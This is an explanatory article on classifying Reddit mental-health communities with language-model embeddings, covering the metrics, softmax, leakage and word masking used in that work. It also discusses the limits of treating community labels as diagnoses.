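# Classifying online communities by psychiatric disorder with language-model embeddings, and the risks of inferring mental illness from text

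## What does it mean to classify an online community by psychiatric disorder?

In *Topological data mapping of online hate speech, misinformation, and general mental health*, Alexander and Wang (2025) trained a computer program on posts from forums about psychiatric disorders, then used it to classify 218 batches of posts from forums known for hate speech. Three men's forums supplied 156 of the batches. The program labeled 85 of the 218 batches, including some from the men's forums, "narcissistic personality disorder".

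Classifying an online community by psychiatric disorder means using software to identify which of several disorder-themed forums a piece of writing, or a whole forum's writing, most resembles. Researchers turn the text into numbers with a language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to learn the patterns of language. They then train a second program, called a classifier, to match those numbers to a fixed set of labels. The result is a comparison between texts, but it is easy to mistake for a diagnosis because the labels are usually names of disorders.

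### Disorder communities

Studies of this kind mostly use Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits. Each subreddit is devoted to one subject and has a name that starts with r/, such as r/depression. Under Reddit's *Content Policy*, users create and run the communities, some of them serve as moderators who enforce each community's rules, and nobody has to use a real name. A disorder community is one that describes itself as being about a psychiatric disorder, though its members need not have that disorder.

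The forum r/OCD, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had about 180,000 users in June 2023 and welcomed the family and friends of people with the condition. Sun, Pittenger and Ching (2025), in *Analyzing the Contents of a Large, Public Online Peer Support Forum*, read all 132 posts and 739 comments that users added there on one day in August 2023. In most of them (512), people compared experiences with others who had similar fears. Ways of coping came up in 280 and treatment in 118. In 69, people discussed whether a fear or habit could be OCD. Some of those writers already had a diagnosis, while others seemed new to the subject.

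People turn to such forums partly because other help is hard to get and partly because of stigma. Glossop, Lindroos Čermáková and colleagues (2026), in *Who uses mental health support forums, and why?*, surveyed 791 users of seven British forums and interviewed twenty. The interviewees valued forums because they were easy to reach and didn't require speaking. In Southport, the area with the longest waits, people referred to the National Health Service's talking therapies in 2021–22 waited 229 days on average for a first treatment. The adolescents whose Reddit posts appear in *‘Remember, You Are Not Alone’* (2025) often felt let down by professionals and feared rejection by family and friends. Sun and colleagues point out that people with OCD may tell an anonymous forum about taboo thoughts they would keep from a doctor. The general forum r/mentalhealth grew from 20,000 members in 2016 to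 530,000 in mid-2025.

Glossop and colleagues cite an estimate that about nine in ten forum users never post, so even a complete archive of a community contains writing from only a small minority of its members.

### What a diagnosis requires

A diagnosis is a clinician's judgement that a person meets the published criteria for a disorder. American psychiatrists generally use the criteria in the fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5). For major depression, a person must have had at least five of nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with work, relationships or another part of life, and the clinician must rule out other explanations, such as a drug, a physical illness or a history of mania. For personality disorders, the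 criteria instead require a lasting pattern of experience and behaviour that appears across many situations and goes back to adolescence or early adulthood.

Very little of this is visible in a post. Someone who writes "I can't get out of bed" may have had a bad week or a bad year. A clinician would ask which, and would also ask about things the person has not thought to mention. Alexander and Wang acknowledge as a limit of their study that diagnoses apply to individuals, while their program sorted the pooled writing of many users.

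### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The model first breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a list of numbers for each token and adjusts that list, layer by layer, based on the other tokens, so that "depression" in a weather report gets different numbers from "depression" in a post about low mood. Some models then average these lists into one list for the whole text. *Algorithmic Classification of Psychiatric Disorder–Related Spontaneous Communication Using Large Language Model Embeddings* (Shewcraft, 2025) uses one such model, GritLM-7B, to sort posts from seven disorder communities.

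The OpenAI model that Alexander and Wang used turns any text, whether it has ten words or a thousand, into a list of 1,536 numbers. A single number usually doesn't stand for anything a person could name, such as sadness. The information is in which texts have lists that are close together. Developers usually train the model on pairs of texts, adjusting it until related texts have lists that are close together and unrelated texts have lists that are far apart.

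The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which shows how nearly two lists point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1.

If a model gave each text only two numbers, a post about panic attacks might get (3, 4) and a post about exam nerves (4, 3). The products add up to 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and each list has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The cosine similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, which means the two posts are very close. If a post about bicycle repair gets (4, −3), its products with the panic post add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Many papers instead report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04 for the first pair.

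The same calculation works for whole communities. In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) averaged the embeddings of the posts from each of 28 subreddits, then computed the cosine distance between every two averages. Alexander and Wang joined many users' posts together before computing what they call a "distilled" embedding. "Pooled" is a plainer name, though engineers also use "pooling" for averaging the lists of numbers for individual tokens inside a model like GritLM-7B. Studies that train a classifier don't need to compute cosines, because the classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of numbers go with which community.

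### Scoring a classifier

Researchers evaluate a classifier by giving it posts whose origin they know and counting its correct and incorrect labels. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 posts, 100 come from r/ptsd, a forum about post-traumatic stress disorder. The classifier labels 80 of the 1,000 posts as r/ptsd.

| | Came from r/ptsd | Came from elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled r/ptsd | 60 | 20 | 80 |
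| Given another label | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right, here 60 of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier found, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two figures, so a classifier that labelled every post r/ptsd would have an F1 of only 0.18, with perfect recall but a precision of 0.10. Accuracy is less useful here because a program that never used the r/ptsd label would still be right about whether a post belongs to r/ptsd 90% of the time, compared with 94% for this classifier.

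A classifier computes a score for each post before it assigns a label. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a random true case gets a higher score than a random other case. If two r/ptsd posts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three posts from elsewhere score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the r/ptsd post scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier can have a high AUC but a middling F1, because ranking posts well is easier than labeling each one correctly. For r/bpd, a forum about borderline personality disorder, Shewcraft reports an AUC of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.63.

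In these calculations, a prediction of r/ptsd counts as right if the post came from r/ptsd, whether a patient or a worried parent wrote it. Every figure above would stay the same even if half the people who write there had never had the disorder.

### A post, a community and a person

Community classification measures how closely a post, or the combined writing of a community's members, resembles the writing in a forum such as r/ptsd. It doesn't involve examining anyone, so it doesn't show that a particular person has post-traumatic stress disorder.

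Showing that a post or forum resembles r/ptsd doesn't establish that the people writing there have PTSD, which needs separate evidence. The post might be by a nurse. A veterans' forum could resemble r/ptsd because both discuss combat, even if most of its members are well. Shewcraft acknowledges that posters may lack a formal diagnosis or may be caregivers, but the paper's summary still describes the posts as communication "from 7 different psychiatric disorders", when the data came from seven subreddits.

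*TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for language models used in mental health, treats some community names as disorders. One task gives the model sixteen posts by one user and asks which "potential mental disorder" fits best. The five permitted answers include SuicideWatch and offmychest, which are subreddits for people with thoughts of suicide and people who want to get something off their chest. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) is more careful and treats a post in a disorder community as a "potential instance" of the disorder, so the community's name is a proxy label for a diagnosis. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies 89,605 Reddit posts by 739 people who had written that they had a diagnosis, is stricter still and defines the distress it measures as a property of the text,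 separate from clinical status or symptom severity.

### From word counts to embeddings

Researchers tried to infer mental health from social media well before these models existed. Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, found 75 studies from 2013 to 2018, of which 30 used Twitter and 13 used Reddit. Many of the programs counted words. Some used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a tool that sorts words into categories such as negative emotion, and others counted n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words. To find people with a disorder, 17 of the studies searched for users' own statements, such as "I was diagnosed with", and 25 used the communities or accounts that people had joined or followed. In 2015, Glen Coppersmith and colleagues compared the language of ten groups of Twitter users who had reported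 their own diagnoses, and other teams later applied the method to Reddit. The target was usually a person. Of the 75 studies, 47 predicted the state of an individual user, and 25 labelled posts and then drew a conclusion about the account's owner.

Some of the later studies in that review already used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. From 2018, models such as Google's BERT made the list depend on the surrounding words, and by the early 2020s OpenAI was selling embeddings of whole texts through an online service. This removed most of the labour, because researchers no longer had to decide which words to count. Shewcraft could sort more than 37,000 posts with a standard classifier on its default settings. The drawback is that researchers cannot read an embedding the way they can read a list of word counts.

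Researchers in computer science, medical schools and industry do this work with different aims. Chancellor and De Choudhury describe the hope of identifying people at risk early and reaching those whom clinics miss. Facebook had already adopted similar methods for suicide prevention when they wrote. Public health researchers are interested in whole populations. Kamarudin, Beigi and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media for Mental Health*, want social media data to inform government policy, and *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) applies the idea to people who report having ADHD or autism. Shewcraft and two co-authors, who work for the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, discuss more objective ways to diagnose patients and follow their response to treatment, which would also be very useful in drug trials. Alexander and Wang focus on hate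 speech and suggest that messages against it could borrow from therapies for the disorders whose forums it most resembles.

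## How is such a classifier built, and how well does it sort posts by community?

Studies of this kind follow much the same steps, whatever their aim. Researchers collect posts, label each one with the community it came from and remove text that obviously reveals the community. They then compute embeddings, train a classifier on some of the posts and test it on the rest. Many also plot the posts in two dimensions. Shewcraft's study of seven disorder communities is a useful example because it uses standard methods throughout. Its classifier named the right community for 73% of posts, compared with 31% if it had always answered r/depression.

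### Collecting and labelling the posts

The posts come from the Reddit Mental Health Dataset, which Low, Rumker and colleagues built for *Natural Language Processing Reveals Vulnerable Mental Health Support Groups* (2020), a study of how people wrote before and during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The dataset covers 826,961 users of 28 subreddits from 2018 to 2020. Fifteen of the subreddits are about a particular problem, such as r/ptsd, r/alcoholism or r/lonely. Two are broader (r/mentalhealth and r/COVID19_support), and eleven are unrelated to mental health, including r/jokes, r/guns and r/legaladvice. Shewcraft took posts from December 2018 to December 2019 in seven of the fifteen specialised subreddits: r/depression, r/adhd, r/anxiety, r/bpd, r/schizophrenia, r/ptsd and r/bipolarreddit.

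Each post is labelled with the name of its subreddit, so researchers can use tens of thousands of posts without labelling them by hand. This also makes the labels weak evidence of a diagnosis. In Low and colleagues' data for 2019, 5% of posts came from people who claimed a diagnosis, for instance by writing that they had obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Researchers also have to decide how many posts to take from one person. If somebody has written forty posts in r/bpd, a classifier can learn that person's phrasing instead of what the community shares. Low and colleagues used one post per user for their classifiers. In Shewcraft's selection, 99.8% of users had only one or two posts, and nobody had posts in more than one of the seven communities. The lack of overlap between communities makes the sorting cleaner than it would be in practice, since many people have more than one disorder and could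 reasonably post in two forums.

### Removing giveaway words

A post that mentions "my ADHD" is easy to place in r/adhd, and a classifier that relies on such words hasn't learned much. Low and colleagues left the disorder names in the posts. Their classifiers used word counts and similar features, and the word that counted most towards r/adhd was "adhd", while for r/ptsd it was "ptsd".

Researchers can mask such words, replacing them with a neutral marker, or drop every post that contains one, as Shewcraft did. For each community, the table shows the words or parts of words that led to a post's removal, beside some of the words that Low and colleagues found most typical there and that the filter doesn't catch.

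| Community | Posts removed if they contained | Typical words that the filter leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| r/adhd | adhd, attention, hyperact | Adderall, Vyvanse, focus, forget |
| r/anxiety | anxiety | anxious, panic attack |
| r/bipolarreddit | bipolar | manic, mania, lithium |
| r/bpd | borderline, bpd | fp (forum shorthand for "favourite person") |
| r/depression | depress | cry, bed |
| r/ptsd | ptsd, post-traumatic, post traumatic | trauma, flashback, nightmare |
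| r/schizophrenia | schiz | hallucination, delusion, voices, paranoid |

Doctors prescribe the stimulants Adderall and Vyvanse for ADHD, and lithium is a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. A post about a new lithium dose would pass the filter and still be easy to match to its community. The filter also removes some posts that would be useful for studying symptoms. For example, an r/adhd post about being unable to pay attention describes the condition, but the filter excludes it because it contains the word "attention".

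The filter also has a gap because it checks each post only for the name of its own community's disorder. Posts in r/bpd can still mention PTSD, but the remaining posts in r/ptsd can't, so any post containing the word "PTSD" must come from one of the other six communities. Names of other disorders were already strong negative signs in Low and colleagues' unfiltered data, where "bpd" and "ptsd" both counted against r/adhd. Shewcraft doesn't report how much of the classifier's accuracy depends on such clues, but acknowledges that the embeddings may separate communities partly by subject.

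### Computing the embeddings

GritLM-7B, the language model Shewcraft used, has about seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its developers started from a general-purpose model, Mistral 7B, and trained it further both to write text and to produce useful embeddings. Shewcraft used it unchanged, without training it on the Reddit posts.

The model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. When a model generates text, a token's hidden state normally doesn't depend on the tokens after it. To make embeddings, GritLM-7B uses bidirectional attention, so each hidden state depends on the tokens both before and after it. The last step, mean pooling, averages the tokens' final hidden states into one list.

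Suppose a model splits the post "Lost my keys" into three tokens and represents each with two numbers, giving the final hidden states (1.0, 0.1), (0.9, 0.0) and (0.5, 0.5). The first numbers average 0.8 and the second numbers average 0.2, so the post's embedding is (0.8, 0.2). Real embeddings are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same. Because every token has equal weight in the average, one revealing sentence in a long post may change the embedding very little.

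### Training the classifier

The simplest classifier in common use is logistic regression with softmax. For each label k it has a list of weights wₖ, with one weight for each number in the embedding x, and a constant bₖ. It first computes a score for each label by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products:

zₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With m labels, the probability of label k is:

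pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ)]

Here exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. It is always positive, even when the score z is negative. This example uses the embedding (0.8, 0.2) from above, three labels with the weights shown, and constants of zero.

| Label | Weights | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/adhd | (2, 0) | 2×0.8 + 0×0.2 = 1.6 | 4.95 | 0.54 |
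| r/ptsd | (0, 2) | 0×0.8 + 2×0.2 = 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.16 |
| r/anxiety | (1, 1) | 1×0.8 + 1×0.2 = 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | 9.16 | 1.00 |

The classifier's answer is r/adhd, with a probability of 0.54.

Training adjusts the weights to give the correct labels high probabilities. The usual measure of error for one post is the negative logarithm of the probability of its correct label. If the post came from r/adhd, the error is −ln 0.54, or about 0.62. If it came from r/ptsd, the error is −ln 0.16, or about 1.8. The training program moves each label's weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. For the correct label, it adds a small multiple of (1 − p) times the embedding to the weights, where p is the label's predicted probability. For every other label, it subtracts the same multiple of p times the embedding. If r/adhd is the correct label and the multiple is 0.5, one step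 on this post raises the probability of r/adhd from 0.54 to 0.60. The program repeats this over thousands of posts until the error stops falling.

### Why "none of these" is not an answer

Softmax divides each label's share by the total of all the shares, so the probabilities always sum to 1. The classifier therefore has to output one of the labels it was trained on, even when none fits.

Suppose a post about repairing a bicycle has the embedding (−2, −1). With the weights above, its scores are −4 for r/adhd, −2 for r/ptsd and −3 for r/anxiety, all far below the scores of the post about lost keys. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores that are all low can still produce a high probability. Here the probabilities are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The classifier labels the bicycle post r/ptsd, with a higher probability than it gave the lost-keys post for r/adhd.

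A probability of 0.67 from a classifier with three labels therefore assumes that one of the three is correct. Shewcraft's classifier has seven labels, all disorder communities, so it would assign one of them even to a recipe or a football report.

Adding a label for ordinary posts is a partial remedy. Hasan, Saquer and Zhang (2025), in *Mental Multi-class Classification on Social Media*, used posts from r/Politics, r/Sports, r/BicycleTouring and r/Confidence for this label. This helps with posts similar to those in the four forums, but a text unlike anything in the training data still gets whichever label scores highest. The classifier can also wrongly give the extra label to posts that belong under another one. Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on nine labels, including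 "normal", and it labelled about a quarter of the ADHD posts "normal".

Low and colleagues instead trained 15 separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each specific support community, so a post could get "no" from all of them. Each classifier learned to separate its community from a mixture of the other subreddits, so "yes" means only that a post looks more like that community than like the mixture. On r/COVID19_support, a forum that was new in 2020, the r/SuicideWatch classifier said "yes" to 26% of the posts. Some of those people may have been in danger, but we can't tell how many from this figure, because the classifier measures how similar the wording is.

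### Gradient-boosted trees

Shewcraft used a different classifier, XGBoost, a program for building gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on single numbers in the embedding, such as whether the 312th number is above 0.07. The end point a post reaches raises or lowers its score for one label by a set amount. XGBoost builds the trees in rounds and fits each new round to the errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can capture combinations that logistic regression does not, since a high value in one position can count towards r/ptsd in some posts and against it in others, depending on the other numbers in the embedding.

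Shewcraft kept the default settings: 100 rounds, no more than six tests in a row, and a learning rate of 0.3, so the program applies only 30% of each correction. Softmax then turns the seven total scores into probabilities, so the program must still assign every post to one of the seven communities. Because r/depression had 11,513 posts and r/bipolarreddit only 1,711, Shewcraft also gave more weight to errors on posts from smaller communities. A mistake on a post from r/bipolarreddit counted 6.7 times as much as one on a post from r/depression.

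### Testing on posts the classifier has not seen

A flexible classifier can get nearly all its training posts right by memorising them, so researchers test it on posts they held back. Shewcraft used 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the posts into ten groups, here of about 3,700 each, trains the classifier on nine and tests it on the tenth. It repeats this with each group as the test group, so every post gets one label from a classifier that didn't train on it. The test is fair only if the groups are really separate, and a random split doesn't guarantee that. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, found that 29% of the test posts in a random split of another Reddit collection were near-copies of training posts.

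These are Shewcraft's results for the 37,195 posts:

| Community | Posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/adhd | 7,568 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| r/anxiety | 6,391 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| r/bipolarreddit | 1,711 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| r/bpd | 5,849 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| r/depression | 11,513 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| r/ptsd | 1,954 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| r/schizophrenia | 2,209 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

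(The article's running text gives the F1 scores of r/bipolarreddit and r/bpd the wrong way round. The precision and recall figures confirm the ones here.)

Overall accuracy was 0.73, so the classifier mislabelled about 10,000 posts. Its most common mistake was labelling posts from r/bpd, r/anxiety or r/bipolarreddit as r/depression. Based on the precision and recall in the table, it wrongly labelled roughly 3,400 posts as r/depression. Shewcraft suggests that this happened because people in these forums write in similar ways, and because weighting the errors didn't fully offset the size of r/depression. Both explanations are plausible, and the study can't separate them. Training on equal numbers of posts from each community would have helped to do so.

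The classifier performed best on r/adhd. Shewcraft's explanation is that people write about ADHD differently because, unlike the other six conditions, it is a disorder of brain development. The cause could equally be that posts in r/adhd name distinctive medicines, which the word filter didn't remove.

### How an AUC of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.73 can describe the same classifier

Shewcraft reports AUCs from 0.89 for r/bpd to 0.97 for r/adhd, and 0.95 combined. These are much higher than the accuracy of 0.73, but both measures are calculated from the same probabilities.

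Accuracy counts a post as correct only if its true label scores higher than the other six. AUC is more lenient because it compares the scores that different posts get for one label. If a post from r/bpd gets a probability of 0.40 for r/depression, 0.35 for r/bpd and 0.25 for the other five labels combined, it counts as an error for accuracy. But a typical post from r/adhd or r/schizophrenia might get only 0.03 for r/bpd, so the misclassified post still ranks above nearly all of them and improves the AUC for r/bpd.

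A rough calculation shows how accuracy can be much lower than AUC. If the correct label ranked first for 73% of posts and second for the other 27%, it would rank above all six wrong labels in the first group and five of the six in the second, for an average of 0.73 + 0.27 × 5/6, or about 95%, of the wrong labels. The combined AUC is calculated a little differently because it also compares labels across posts, but a classifier that usually ranks the correct label near the top when it makes a mistake will still have a high AUC and a much lower accuracy.

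Accuracy is a better guide than AUC to how well the classifier performs when it gives each post a single label, but it needs a baseline. Since 11,513 of the 37,195 posts came from r/depression, a program that gave every post that label would have an accuracy of 0.31. Its AUC would be 0.5, because it would score all posts the same.

### How much the language model matters

Shewcraft repeated the test with embeddings from two other sources, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Sentence-BERT, an earlier method from 2019. The posts and the type of classifier stayed the same.

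| Embeddings | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GritLM-7B | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

The newer models did much better than Sentence-BERT but differed little from each other.

More recent work has higher scores, though the tasks differ. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding model on all 28 subreddits in the Reddit Mental Health Dataset, adjusting the language model itself along with the classifier's weights. Accuracy reached about 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.87 for the larger. Both figures come from the training curve, so they may overstate how well the models would sort new posts. The task is also easier than Shewcraft's in one way, because it includes subreddits such as r/jokes and r/personalfinance, which should be easy to tell from r/ptsd.

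Hasan and colleagues had the highest scores, with F1 between 0.91 and 0.99 for six disorder communities and the ordinary posts. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model from 2019, so the high scores didn't come from using a newer model. Their posts were easier to sort because they kept only users who had stated a diagnosis and removed anyone who had posted in two or more of the disorder communities. They also don't describe removing the disorders' names, whereas Shewcraft's study, which includes five of the same six disorders, classified posts without those names. The gap between 0.73 and 0.91 or more probably has more to do with the choice of posts than with the choice of model.

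Kallstenius and colleagues' results also suggest that accurate sorting doesn't depend on a language model. On 60,889 Reddit and Twitter posts with nine labels, a classifier that used word frequencies and no embeddings was 91.9% accurate. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was 88.6% accurate after fine-tuning and 58.7% before. The team attributes an unknown part of the classifiers' accuracy to each forum's own vocabulary and conventions, and describes the task as separating "language communities". They also call their accuracy figures upper bounds, because the data had no usernames, so the same person's posts could be in both the training and test sets.

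Very capable models can do some of the sorting without training on labelled posts. *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (Kim, Imieye and Yin, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with three standard classifiers, which used embeddings from a model called MPNet, at telling apart posts about depression, anxiety and PTSD. The classifiers' accuracy and F1 scores ranged from about 0.67 to 0.79, and GPT-5.5's from about 0.83 to 0.90. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 describe each writer's mental state in a sentence or two, then computed embeddings of the descriptions. Using these embeddings raised the scores of one classifier, a support vector machine, from about 0.75–0.79 to 0.79–0.84, and people could read and check the descriptions.

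GPT-5.5 also had to choose from a list. The prompt instructed it to act as a mental health expert and "determine the user's mental health condition". This was a request to diagnose a person, but the researchers could only score whether the answer matched a label on a post.

A classifier also needs testing on the kind of text it will be used for. Alexander and Wang's classifier was 86% accurate when they trained it on single posts and tested it on pooled embeddings, but only 45% accurate the other way round.

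### Maps of posts in two dimensions

Papers in this field often include a scatter plot in which each dot is a post and each colour a community. To plot an embedding of a thousand or so numbers, a program first has to reduce it to two. The most common choice is UMAP, short for Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection. It finds each post's nearest neighbours among the full embeddings, then arranges the posts on a flat surface, pulling neighbours together and pushing other posts apart until the layout stabilises. One setting controls how many neighbours it looks for, which Shewcraft set to 50, and another controls how tightly the dots can crowd together. Shewcraft chose both settings by looking at the results.

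On Shewcraft's map, r/anxiety is in the middle and touches all the other communities. It overlaps with r/bpd and r/depression, while r/ptsd, r/adhd, r/schizophrenia and r/bipolarreddit form distinct clusters. The classifier, which used the full embeddings rather than the map, still mislabelled half of the r/bipolarreddit posts, the worst result for any of the seven communities.

Such disagreements are expected, because a flat map can't preserve all the distances. Three points on a page can be equally far apart, as the corners of a triangle, but a fourth would have to be above or below the page. Seven points that are all equally far apart need six dimensions. If the seven communities were all equally different, any flat map would have to show some as closer together than others.

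UMAP prioritises small neighbourhoods, and *InfoClus* (2025) describes it and a similar method, t-SNE, as "flexibly warping larger distances" to do so. The gap between two clusters is therefore a poor measure of how different they are. In a test on digits in *EmbedOR* (2025), UMAP put the 1s far from the 4s and 7s, though these digits are easy to confuse in the original data. The clusters can also mislead. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) compares UMAP's maps of real single-cell data and of an artificial dataset whose points are all almost equally far apart. The two maps looked much the same, apart from the positions of the clusters.

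Shewcraft redrew the map with different settings and random starting points, and the same pattern appeared. The pattern is therefore not an accident of one run, but it could still be a distortion that UMAP produces every time.

Low and colleagues based one of their main findings on distances in a two-dimensional map. They reduced 346 features of each post to two with a version of UMAP that also uses the community labels, then measured how far apart the communities were in successive 15-day periods of early 2020. As posts about COVID-19 increased, other support communities moved closer to r/healthanxiety, with a correlation of −0.96. The team repeated the procedure on 50 random samples and compared the changes with normal variation in 2019, so the trend is unlikely to be noise. Measuring the distances in the original 346 features would have shown whether the trend depends on the map.

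De Grandi, Raballo and colleagues (2024), in *The Emotional Spectrum of LLMs*, used a language model to estimate the mix of emotions in posts from the same dataset. On their t-SNE map, r/schizophrenia is near r/ptsd, and r/depression is near r/lonely. They also calculated cosine similarities from the full emotional profiles. Unlike distances on the map, these scores can be compared with one another. Similarity to r/SuicideWatch was 0.97 for r/depression, 0.85 for r/bpd and 0.58 for r/lonely.

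## Do these classifiers detect symptoms, subject matter or forum habits?

A classifier can score highly by learning any consistent difference between communities' posts, and the score doesn't show which difference it learned. Researchers hope the difference comes from symptoms, because a disorder may change how people write, but it could also come from the subjects each community discusses or from its slang and customs. A score can also be high because copies of the same posts are in both the training and the test data.

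*Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* (Hammad and Rababah, 2026) lists the words that best distinguished five disorder communities on Reddit, excluding the disorders' names. As in Low and colleagues' data, the words for schizophrenia include symptoms and those for bipolar disorder include medicines. The words for depression include "school", "parents", "college", "job" and "money", which may reflect the posters' ages more than their illness.

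### Copies in the test data

Leakage is overlap between training and test data that inflates a classifier's test score. Hammad and Rababah measured its effect on Reddit posts of at least 500 words. Some language models can't take in a post that long, so researchers often cut long posts into chunks. They also often duplicate random chunks from the smaller communities until every community has as many as the largest. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, chunks of one post and copies of one chunk can end up in both. The classifier can then label a test chunk correctly because it was trained on the same chunk.

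Hammad and Rababah tested three standard classifiers both ways. The scores below are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for all the labels and weight each label equally, however many posts it has.

| Classifier | Chunks made and copied before the split | Posts split first |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.658 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.834 | 0.633 |
| XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.670 |

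XGBoost, which Shewcraft also used, is flexible enough to memorise its training data, and its performance fell the most in the proper test. Its large lead over logistic regression in the flawed test almost disappeared.

Leakage is also common outside mental health research. Kapoor and Narayanan found documented leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields, according to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a dataset for predicting which customers will leave a phone company.

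Boulila and colleagues looked for leakage in 262,276 Reddit entries labelled anxiety, depression, schizophrenia or suicidal ideation. Of these entries, 149,195 were original posts. A program had made the rest from these by replacing words with synonyms and deleting words at random, a common way to enlarge small groups. The schizophrenia group had 500 original posts and 34,500 altered copies, an average of 69 for each original.

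They first split the entries at random, as many studies do, and searched for near-duplicates. They broke each text into overlapping runs of five words and flagged a test entry if the runs it shared with a training entry made up at least 80% of the distinct runs in the two texts combined. This flagged 29.1% of the test entries. They then matched each altered copy to the original it most resembled, and found that 50.2% of the test entries shared an origin with a training entry. For schizophrenia, the figure was 100%. Deleting the near-duplicates wouldn't have solved the problem, because 30% of the remaining test entries also shared an origin with a training entry but were worded too differently for the search to catch.

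To avoid testing on near-copies of training posts, the team split the original posts first and used altered copies only for training. The best combination of three language models had a macro-F1 of 0.844. Individual models' F1 scores for schizophrenia were between 0.62 and 0.77, whereas the team says they come close to 1 when altered copies are in both the training and test sets. The lower scores are also uncertain, because the test set had only 75 schizophrenia posts.

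The clean split may still have some leakage. The data, like those of Kallstenius and colleagues, had no usernames, so one person's posts could be in both the training and test sets. Research cited in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (Utsa, 2026) found that this overlap raised scores by 5 to 10 percentage points in author-identification tests.

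### Hiding the giveaway words

After removing the copies, Boulila and colleagues tested how much the models relied on particular words. They hid general Reddit vocabulary, such as "subreddit", "mods" and "throwaway", then also the names of conditions and related words, such as "depressed" and "antipsychotics". They compared the models with a much simpler classifier that used only the frequency of words and word pairs, giving more weight to rarer ones.

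| Test | Macro-F1 | Anxiety | Depression | Schizophrenia | Suicidal ideation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, full text | 0.844 | 0.884 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.969 |
| Reddit vocabulary hidden | 0.845 | 0.884 | 0.756 | 0.772 | 0.968 |
| Condition names hidden too | 0.753 | 0.800 | 0.711 | 0.537 | 0.965 |
| Word-count classifier, full text | 0.748 | 0.790 | 0.574 | 0.682 | 0.945 |

Hiding the Reddit vocabulary made no difference, but people use those words all over the site, so they were unlikely to distinguish one community from another. The test doesn't cover slang specific to one community, such as "fp" in r/bpd.

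Hiding condition names clearly lowered the score, especially for schizophrenia. The drop to 0.753 may exaggerate how much the models depended on those names, because they weren't trained on text with missing words and may have performed worse because of the gaps. Boulila and colleagues prefer the score of 0.792 on the 54.6% of test posts that never name a condition. By that measure, the names help, but most of the score doesn't depend on them.

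The score for suicidal ideation barely changes in any of these tests, but a high score is easy to get for this label. About 85% of the test posts have it, so a program that gave it to every post would have an F1 of 0.92. On a separate Reddit collection with posts about depression and suicidal ideation, the same models had an F1 of 0.72 for suicidal ideation. The models may have learned something about how the original collection was put together, and hiding words from them can't reveal that.

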